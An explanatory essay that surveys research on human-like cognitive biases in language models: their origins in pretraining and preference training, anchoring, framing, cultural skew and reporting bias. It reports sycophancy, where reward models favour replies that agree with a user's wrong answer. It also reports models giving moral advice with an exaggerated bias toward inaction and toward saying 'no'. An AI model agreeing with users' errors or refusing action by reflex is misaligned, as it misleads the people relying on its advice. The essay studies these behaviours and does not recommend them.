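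Most of the increase came from preferences that disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt. The preferences that remained after rewording were more often ones the model already had after pretraining. The researchers could trace only a small fraction of the model's favourite answers to a particular training example.

Human bias can also enter a model through ratings. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model without changing its original behavior too much. The chatbot can therefore pick up raters' tastes as well as their knowledge.

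One of those tastes is for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer that a pretrained model considered more probable the more helpful of the two. In the researchers' mathematical model, training on such ratings changes the probability of each answer as follows, before rescaling:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

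Here α is how strongly raters prefer familiar text, and β is how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Suppose α and β are equal, so γ is 2, and raters see no difference in quality between 10 cents and 5 cents. Training then raises the probability of the wrong answer from 70% to 84%, just as a temperature of 0.5 did. If raters spot the mistake, the quality term favours the right answer, but they may well miss it, as people often did in Fabio and colleagues' pretest.

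Preference training can exaggerate a majority view even when people have no preference for familiar text. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the trained model chooses apples by 90% to 10%. In theory the split can reach 100% to 0%, even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly.

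Raters may also reward a chatbot for agreeing with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. So the reward models usually favoured the correction, but training a chatbot to maximise their scores would still make it more agreeable on a large minority of questions.

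Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can seem more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. A rater who believes the ball costs 10 cents will prefer the reply that confirms it, so the rater's bias enters the reward. Reward models also have style preferences, such as a strong one for structured answers, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links these to the models' training data.

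### Rewards for checked answers

Rewarding a model for answers that pass a check can correct an error that most of the original writers made. If α is 0 and β is 0.25 in the formula above, and quality is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, training multiplies the right answer's weight by *e*⁴, or about 55. Its probability rises from 30% to 96%. This works only if the model already produces the right answer sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

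Programs can't check the answers to most questions of judgement, such as how much to budget for a project, but models might still apply the careful habits they learned from mathematics. The evidence so far is discouraging, though limited. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six decision biases in four families of models and found that models that reasoned at length before answering were not reliably less biased than their counterparts that didn't.

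Kraishan's test had only 30 scenarios. For two of the model families, it compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so it tested the effect of thinking longer, not the effect of the training. Nothing in Vo and colleagues' results suggests that training with checked rewards reduces habits it doesn't target either, since one answer dominated on more prompts after that training than before it.

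### Swapping the examples between models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage of training matters most for a model's biases. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model's developers had used a different set of instructions and example answers to turn it into an assistant. The researchers trained each pretrained model on both sets, three times per set, with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples.

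They then measured 32 biases by asking each question in two versions. In a test of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), one version asks a manager what share of a budget to allocate. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction expected of humans.

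Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same examples, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the examples. On a standard measure of clustering, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by examples and 0.014 for grouping them at random. Even 0.104 is low, so models with the same pretraining still differed a good deal. The random seed also changed some bias scores considerably, though the average of three runs usually preserved the overall pattern.

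Biases "planted in pretraining" were not necessarily visible at that stage. For belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo's score on valid arguments went from 0.04 before its original training on examples to −0.32 afterwards, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the examples, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above it. The examples seem to have brought out a tendency whose direction depended on the pretrained model.

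To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut one set of examples from 15 million to 350,000. Both choices may have kept the models closer to their pretrained state and so exaggerated the role of pretraining. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had trained without LoRA. All four models are far smaller than today's leading chatbots, and the main experiment swapped only training examples, not ratings or rewards for checked answers.

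A more basic problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in pretraining text. The experiment is good evidence that the pretrained model matters more than the examples, but it can't show that human text is the reason.

### Changing the text itself

Yahia and colleagues tested the effect of training text directly by comparing 25 models that had the same design but were trained on different text. The effects on stereotypes were inconsistent. Leaving out text from Reddit reduced gender bias on both of the tests they used, but it reduced racial bias on one and increased it on the other. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised one bias score by 3.7 percentage points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

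Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds. Their overall scores on the same test were typically about 1.2 points from the average, and their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. With only one model for each version of the text, a change of 1.9 points is weak evidence that the text made a difference.

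*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a related experiment on how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Once the researchers had added artificial text that portrayed AI positively, filtering out other discussion of AI made little further difference, and even less after post-training. Neither project measured reasoning errors. Stereotypes are also easier to look for in text than a pattern such as anchoring, which may not be visible in any single sentence.

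### Copied errors or shared shortcuts

Even if pretraining sets a model's biases, the model need not have copied them from people. Any reasoner with limited time, memory or information has to take shortcuts, and very different reasoners may take the same ones. For example, people can save effort on an estimate by starting from a number they have just seen and adjusting it. A model might do something similar even if its training text contained no estimates made this way.

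In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge asked whether human cognitive effects in OpenAI's GPT-3 were "imitated or reinvented". People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, and GPT-3 likewise gave the right answer a higher probability when they were. Shaki and colleagues expected people to write more often about numbers that are close together, so copying from human text should have produced the opposite result. They suggest that the model had something like a mental number line.

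The effect was reversed for months, with GPT-3 more certain about their order when they were consecutive. This could easily come from text, since people often list months in order. The researchers did not count how often either kind of comparison appears in text, so their argument against copying depends on a guess about what people write.

Some biases may come from a model's design rather than from copying or a shared shortcut. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) points to a common design in which each piece of text can draw only on the pieces before it. This predisposes a model to be influenced by the order of information, whatever text it learns from. People are also influenced by order, but presumably for different reasons.

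Copying better explains stereotypes, because a reasoner that had never encountered human opinion would have no reason to link a nationality with laziness. The cause of anchoring is less clear. To investigate it, researchers could train one group of models on artificial text written by simulated people who anchor, and an otherwise identical group on text by simulated people who don't. If only the first group anchored, that would suggest copying. If both groups anchored equally, that would suggest a shortcut or an effect of the model's design. Repeating the experiment with a different model design would help distinguish between those two.

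Giving models more time or capacity could provide further evidence, because a shortcut that saves effort should then fade, whereas a larger model might copy a common error more faithfully. Kraishan found no reliable fall in bias as models reasoned for longer, which counts slightly against the shortcut explanation. But the models did not reason for very long, and on most of the biases their answers tended to move in the opposite direction to people's, which neither explanation predicts.

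## Which human biases language models show

A language model shares a human bias only if it errs in the same direction as people, on the same kind of question, and in response to the same feature of the question. For example, a model shows anchoring if adding an irrelevant number to a question moves its estimate towards that number, as happens with people. If the estimate moves away from the number, or varies just as much when there is no number, the model has a different problem.

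### Errors people don't make, and answers from memory

Some errors look nothing like human ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", which would probably not change a person's mind about a moral dilemma. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, had models play a game in which each puff of air into a balloon earns more money until the balloon bursts and the player loses everything. The models tended either to take no risk or to risk everything every time. None of the seven best-known models they tested behaved like people on most of their measures, so a model can share one bias with people and still behave unlike them in most other ways.

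Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may reach them without working out the problem. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) asked models how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. The answer is 7 hours. Two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got some questions of this type right, apparently because they tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the question.

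Famous questions are a bigger problem because a model may remember the answer, so researchers write new questions with the same trap. Hagendorff and colleagues produced 150, modelled on the three in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting price for the camera is 40 cents, but the right one is 20 cents. The researchers also gave the questions to 455 people, who got 38% right. That is close to the 41% in Frederick's original study, so the new questions were about as hard as the old ones.

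Testing a model on new questions rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have memorised a method. When Hagendorff and colleagues showed a version of GPT-3 about 30 solved problems of the potato-and-camera type, its accuracy on further ones rose from 0% to about 78%. It may have learned only to subtract the price difference from the total and halve the result, which works for every problem of this type but would not help with other kinds of trick question.

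### Biases that shrink as models improve

Early models made many of the mistakes people make. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models for belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One of the arguments was that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much more likely to accept this argument than an equally bad one that concludes that some students are professors.

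The researchers wrote new arguments and gave them to people and to five models from 2023 or earlier. Both people and models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Their main mistake was to accept bad arguments with believable conclusions.

A second task used four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. Participants had to choose two cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. People often choose the 3 instead of the 7, but they find the task easier when the rule is realistic, such as one about the legal drinking age. Three of the five models also clearly did better with realistic rules, and the results for the other two were borderline. On this task, the models were generally more accurate than people, but the content of the rule affected the models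 more.

Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles show how quickly such errors can disappear:

| Percentage of answers to the 150 puzzles | Right | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-3 (a late version) | 5 | 80 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 |

The smallest early models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, because they mostly failed to understand the question. As models improved, they first gave it more often than people do, then almost stopped giving it. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, which helped a little. When asked for the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 still got 88% right and gave the tempting wrong answer 10% of the time.

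Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, looked for a similar trend across a wider range of biases. They put 16 classic questions from psychology and economics to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer most people give) or neither. Ten of the questions concern beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample or whether a run of heads makes tails more likely.

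Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers on all ten of these questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. Compared with older models from the same companies, they gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often and human-like answers about 33 points less often. Larger models gave rational answers about 24 points more often than smaller ones of the same generation, though some of the sizes are unofficial estimates because companies often don't disclose them. One of the questions was a card-selection task like the one above. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got it right every time, while Llama 3 70B made the human error in 76% of its answers.

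Bini and colleagues kept the original questions, so the better models may have remembered the answers. One of their other experiments avoids this problem. They generated random series of numbers in which each value keeps a fixed fraction ρ (rho) of the one before, plus a random shock:

*x*ₜ = ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + shock

If ρ, the share of each value that carries over to the next, is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 0.2 × 50 = 10. People tend to forecast a higher number because they overestimate how much of a high value will carry over. The smaller models made the same mistake, but GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the best forecast. The models could not have memorised these series, so their forecasts are better evidence than their answers to the classic questions that the bias shrinks in larger models.

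The bias did not disappear in the large models, though. When ρ is 0.2, the best forecast five steps ahead is ρ⁵ × 50, which is almost zero, but their forecasts were too high. Telling the models the form of the equation made their one-step forecasts worse, whereas it makes no difference to people's. The models received the series as charts, so some of their errors may have come from misreading the charts.

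### Preferences that become more human-like

The other six questions in Bini and colleagues' set concern preferences, and they showed the opposite trend. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. In another version, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people choose the gamble, even though the final amounts are the same in both versions: $1,500 for the safe option, and either $1,000 or $2,000 for the gamble.

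GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern on this question all 100 times, and Llama 3 70B never did. Across the six questions, newer models gave 23 percentage points fewer rational answers than older ones and 27 points more human-like ones. Larger models also gave fewer rational answers than smaller ones. They gave more human-like answers too, but that difference could be due to chance.

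Some of these answers may not be mistakes. Choosing differently when the outcomes are identical is hard to defend. But the four large models also always preferred a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, as most people do, and not everyone agrees that this is irrational. Bini and colleagues judge the answers by expected utility, a standard that rules out this preference.

Memorization could make models' choices look more human here, because textbooks report what most people choose in these experiments and a model might repeat the published result. Bini and colleagues suggest instead that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more like people's. Coda-Forno and colleagues provide some support for this, since models with that training were about 12% closer to people across ten measures of behaviour.

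In another experiment, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. People invest more when the days that stand out on the chart had high returns. By Bini and colleagues' figures, only Claude 3 Opus clearly leaned the same way as people, and only on one of the two measures. The larger Gemini model still leaned the opposite way, and GPT-4 hardly responded at all. These results give weaker support than Bini and colleagues suggest for their claim that larger models became more human-like in this respect.

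### Does anchoring persist?

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested far more biases, 30 in total. They described 200 situations in which a manager has to make a decision. They then had GPT-4o fill in templates to create five tests of each bias in each situation, for a total of 30,000 tests. Each test has two versions that differ only in the feature that should trigger the bias. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. Since the tests were new, the models could not have remembered the answers.

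Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of the models. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a bias in the same direction as people's, the average was 0.41 for framing (being swayed by how someone describes the options) and 0.39 for anchoring. The models leaned strongly the other way on only two biases, including status quo bias, where they preferred change. The researchers took the human direction from earlier research and did not give their tests to people, so their scores don't measure whether models are more or less biased than people.

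They saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how biased it was. Their finding contradicts Bini and colleagues less than it seems to, because their measure of overall bias ignored direction and so counted inconsistency as bias. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.41, while choosing at random scored 0.54. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had one of the lowest scores even though it failed to choose an answer in a third of the tests. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their paper's title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

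Kraishan ran 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests on newer models that reason at length, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring clearly went in the human direction, and it appeared in all seven models. The average shift was 0.163 of the scale, or about 16 percentage points when a manager is choosing what percentage of a budget to allocate. Framing was reliably reversed, with an average score of −0.34. Irrelevant wording still affects the answers of a model with a reversed bias, but in the opposite direction from the human error.

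Malberg and colleagues had found that framing biased models in the same direction as people, and it is unclear why Kraishan's results differ. His models were newer, but he used only five tests per bias and scored the answers differently. According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases.

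The results on anchoring also seem to conflict, because GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never showed it in Bini and colleagues' experiment. The classic anchoring question is what percentage of the United Nations' members are African countries, which a model can learn in training, while the question of how much of a budget to spend on advertising has no factual answer. This suggests that anchoring fades when a model has learned the answer or can calculate it, and persists when it has to make a judgement.

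The budget question is also a less convincing test of irrationality than the original experiment, where the anchor came from spinning a wheel and was obviously irrelevant. A manager asked about allocating more than 87% might sensibly take it as a hint that a high figure is normal. Kraishan's result is still a good reason not to mention a number to a chatbot before asking for an estimate.

### What survives in a summary

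Models also resemble people in what they leave out when they shorten stories. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, then to shorten the result twice more. They repeated this three-step process five times for each story. The stories came from five earlier experiments in which people had passed them from one person to the next.

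ChatGPT kept the same kinds of material as people had. In a report on running shoes, it was much more likely to keep a warning that the strap could sprain an ankle than a complaint about the smell or a neutral detail. The share of statements it kept was about 52 percentage points higher for threatening statements than for the others, 32 points higher for gossip and other social information than for the rest, and 12 points higher for negative events than for positive ones. When a story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, ChatGPT usually made him a thief rather than a helper.

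In ChatGPT's summaries, details that fitted gender stereotypes, such as a wife cooking for her husband's boss, had an advantage of only 6 points over details that didn't, such as the wife going out for drinks. People at first kept more of the details that went against the stereotype, and favoured the stereotypical ones only later in the chain. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from the first summary, so it matched the human result overall but not at each stage of the chain.

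These preferences are not always errors. Someone buying running shoes needs to know about sprained ankles more than about the smell. Acerbi and Stubbersfield use "bias" to mean a tendency to pass on one kind of content over another, and they accept that some biases may be useful. Most of the experiments used a single story, so ChatGPT may have kept some details because they mattered to the plot. The study used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought the tendencies would probably persist in later models, since developers have little reason to regard most of them as harmful.

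### Moral advice

Models can also be more biased than people. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first of four studies, 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

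Language models' bias toward inaction can be large. In one set of dilemmas, the altruistic choice sometimes required action and sometimes didn't. For example, someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people can make the altruistic choice by staying, which requires no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

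The models also had a bias towards answering "no", which people hardly showed. For example, if someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help, a model might answer "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on the call without helping, which is a contradiction. 404 Media reports that rewording the question this way in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

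The omission bias is therefore an exaggerated human bias, while the preference for "no" is not human-like. The preference for "no" is also more clearly an error, because there is no good reason to give opposite advice when only the phrasing of a question changes. A preference for inaction may sometimes be defensible, since some philosophers think that causing harm really is worse than allowing it.

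*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases and the pretrained model showed neither, so post-training probably introduced them. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and all the models in these studies are now at least two years old.

### Judging groups of people

A model's decisions are a more useful test of prejudice than its stated opinion of an ethnic group, because developers train models not to express prejudice. Bini and colleagues cite work by Bowen and colleagues in which models showed strong racial bias in assessing mortgage applications. ChatGPT's summaries in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's experiment are a milder example, since a model can preserve a stereotype in a summary without endorsing it.

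Models' biased decisions do not always follow the usual human prejudices, though. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas in which the people involved differed in characteristics that discrimination law often protects. Across 50,400 trials, every model favoured some groups over others, but which ones depended on the model and the dilemma. The models that anyone can download favoured marginalised groups more strongly than the others did.

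Capability doesn't reliably remove this kind of bias either. One of the biases Malberg and colleagues tested for was in-group bias, which is favouring members of one's own group. Larger models didn't always show less of it. GPT-4o scored 0.00 and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.63. But Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models tested, scored 0.44, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 0.07.

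### Can better instructions correct a bias?

Telling a model to be rational may reduce its bias slightly. Bini and colleagues asked models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions, though the second increase could be due to chance. Asking them to act as an ordinary investor made their preferences less rational by about the same amount.

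Longer instructions did not help. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility worked no better than the short instruction alone. When the researchers instead summarized the best-known research on human biases in risky choices and told the models to avoid those mistakes, rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. Alternatively, describing how people choose may make those choices a more likely continuation of the text.

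Instructions can also replace one error with another. When Hagendorff and colleagues told a late version of GPT-3 to use algebra on their puzzles, tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but right answers rose only from 5% to 28% because the model made more mistakes of other kinds. Counting only the tempting wrong answers would greatly overstate how much the instruction helped.

More specific instructions may be safer, but they don't always help much. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell on all five tests, but by an average of only 0.015. This was less than a tenth of the original effect and narrowly missed statistical significance. Bowen and colleagues had more success with mortgages, where instructions to make unbiased decisions reduced the racial bias.

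A user can at least check for the bias towards "no" by asking the question both ways in separate conversations. If the advice changes, the wording probably affected it, but advice that stays the same may still be wrong.

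## What human text leaves out

The blind spots in this section are things missing from what people say or notice, whereas a bias is a slant in what they say. For example, a restaurant guide that overrates French food has a bias, which readers can discover by eating at the restaurants. If the guide also omits every restaurant without a website, nothing on its pages looks wrong, and editors who find restaurants online would have trouble noticing the gap.

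People can also fail to see their own biases. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Students in another class rated themselves less biased than their classmates, but no less prone to procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people easily notice in themselves.

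Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, explains that people look for bias in their own thoughts and motives, where it usually leaves no trace, but judge others more by their actions. Teaching people how little introspection reveals removed this difference.

A language model learns from what people wrote down, so it may inherit gaps that its writers never noticed.

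### Missing people

When asked which two of shampoo, hair and beard belong together, people in Western societies tend to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category. People in many other societies more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is for washing hair. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put 20 such questions to an OpenAI model, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies as GPT-3.5. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

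Their main test used the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and trust. They put each question to the model 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. For each country, they calculated how closely the model's answers tracked people's average answers across the survey. They compared these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the countries. The model's answers matched people's less closely in more culturally distant countries, with a correlation of −0.70.

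The model was therefore most like people in societies that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Atari and colleagues think this is most likely because such people wrote most of its training text, though they did not test this. Most of the survey questions have no right answer, so a Western answer isn't a mistake. Another of their tests shows the model's blind spot more clearly. When the researchers asked it how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", it mostly listed personal traits, as WEIRD people do when describing themselves. People elsewhere are more likely to mention family and social roles.

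Newer models still tend to lean towards the West. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten survey questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of values. Two models refused to answer some questions, so they had no position on the map. The other ten models all fell in the half of the map for countries where people value self-expression over economic and physical security.

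All ten models leaned Western, but their exact positions mean much less. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved one model as far as the distance between some countries. For 42% of model-question pairs, variation from chance and wording was larger than the typical difference between models. This makes it hard to tell which model is more Western, but it doesn't explain why they all leaned the same way. Asking every question in English may be part of the reason.

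*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight models with people in six countries. Five models, including GPT-5, gave answers closest to Americans', while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iranians. When told to answer as French people would, all eight were still closer to Americans than to the French. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that naming a country moved models' answers only part of the way towards that country's. The models have evidently learned something about other societies, but they don't fully use it even when asked.

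What human text leaves out could affect the advice people get from AI. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about dilemmas such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, mostly on behalf of users from particular countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so advice that varied little between countries would give the same result. The sizes of these gaps are also uncertain, because the study compared other AI models' ratings of the advice with survey answers on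 related subjects, such as divorce.

Building a model in another country does not reliably solve the problem. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested small models from the United States, Poland and China. The Chinese model matched Chinese respondents worst of all, possibly because it was the smallest of the three. They then gave the Polish model extra training on the five groups it matched worst. It improved on all five, but its worst matches changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

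More text about a group may not be enough either. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models working in Arabic struggled even with some names that appeared often in their training text, because those names also had other meanings.

### Missing commonplaces

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports that in about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". The text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, though the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

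Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things appear in text and how often they occur in the world. People leave out what they expect others to know already and dwell on what is interesting or important. They mention that a pencil is blue, but rarely that one is yellow, because readers expect yellow. Software that treated frequency in text as frequency in the world would rank murder as more common than breathing.

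Text does contain indirect evidence of what people take for granted. Someone who complains that both legs hurt implies that people normally have two. Someone who says they dropped a glass but it didn't break implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested designing software to look for such clues. A model trained to predict text should also learn to use them, because what people take for granted affects what they write next.

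Small models exaggerated reporting bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large models trained only on text could overcome some of it when asked for the typical colours of objects. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found no benefit from size in the models it tested, though training on images helped. People who rely on what others say face the same problem. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours reflected how poorly sighted people's language conveys them.

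More recent evidence concerns models that learn from captioned pictures. Someone posting a photo from a match may write "at the game today!" but won't count the people in it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only 0.1% of the captions in one huge web collection describe where things are relative to each other. Captions also rarely mention what is absent, or what happened before or after.

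The researchers tested whether models had learned these things anyway. In one test, a model had to choose which of four captions correctly said what an object was *not*. People got every question right, OpenAI's o1 got 65% right, and GPT-4o got 22%, slightly worse than guessing. But o1 got 98% right when asked where objects were, so sparse captions don't necessarily leave a permanent gap. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training data, so it is unclear whether o1 overcame the gap because of its size or because it learned from better captions.

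Kamath and colleagues found that increasing both the size and the training data of CLIP, an older kind of model that matches pictures to captions, did not improve its handling of position or time. Its handling of negation improved very little. Asking people for the missing information worked much better. When the instructions asked people to mention something absent, 52 captions in 100 did so, compared with 2 in 100 under standard instructions. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so today's may do better.

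### Missing corrections

Most published writing also leaves out the mistakes its author made. A textbook gives the solution to a problem without the failed attempts that came before it. Training text like this contains many examples of finished reasoning but far fewer of people noticing an error and going back.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models with the same mistake in two positions. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own reply already contains the 3. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's mistake but not its own.

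If *A* is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer after a mistake, the size of the blind spot is

1 − *A*(own mistake) / *A*(user's mistake).

Tsui tested 14 models that had not had special training to reason at length, and found they could correct mistakes that came from a user but were less likely to correct the same mistakes when they were their own. This blind spot averaged about 65%. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it recovered from 80% of users' mistakes but only 28% of its own.

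Tsui traced the problem to post-training. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that might signal a change of mind, compared with 30 or more in two collections of answers written by reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 of these reasoning-model answers reduced one small model's blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after a mistake reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without any training.

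Reasoning models had little or no blind spot of this kind. Developers reward these models for right final answers, including those reached by going back and fixing a mistake. The models can therefore learn to correct themselves even if people rarely published their own corrections.

But the 65% figure comes from mistakes that Tsui planted, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes came from a user, the models corrected only 4–11% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, in which case prompting them to think again would not have helped.

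### Can a model see past its sources?

A model trained on human writing may learn things that people have missed, because no person has read all of its training text, and one writer may discuss at length what another leaves out. Foreign visitors to the US, for example, complain that shops add sales tax at the till, which Americans rarely mention.

A model can also combine what different authors know. One researcher may report that a drug thins the blood, and another that patients with a certain disease have unusually thick blood, without either having read the other's work. A model that has learned from both could suggest trying the drug for that disease, even if no one has proposed it in writing.

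Combining opinions can help too. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a model that gave the majority's answer would be far more accurate than any one person.

Mathematics provides the clearest example of a model going beyond its sources. Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. It was the first valid proof in 167 years, so Claude can't have copied it. Alpöge worked on the proof too, so it doesn't show what the model could have done alone, but learning from human text evidently didn't limit Claude to what people already knew.

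Combining text from many writers does not help when they all leave out the same things. Kamath and colleagues tested a version of CLIP whose training data also included captions translated from other languages. It did worse than the English-only version on three of the four skills, which suggests that people writing in different languages leave out much the same information.

Combining opinions can make a shared error worse. If 101 people each have only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker can expose such an error no matter how many people believe it, but many questions have no such check.

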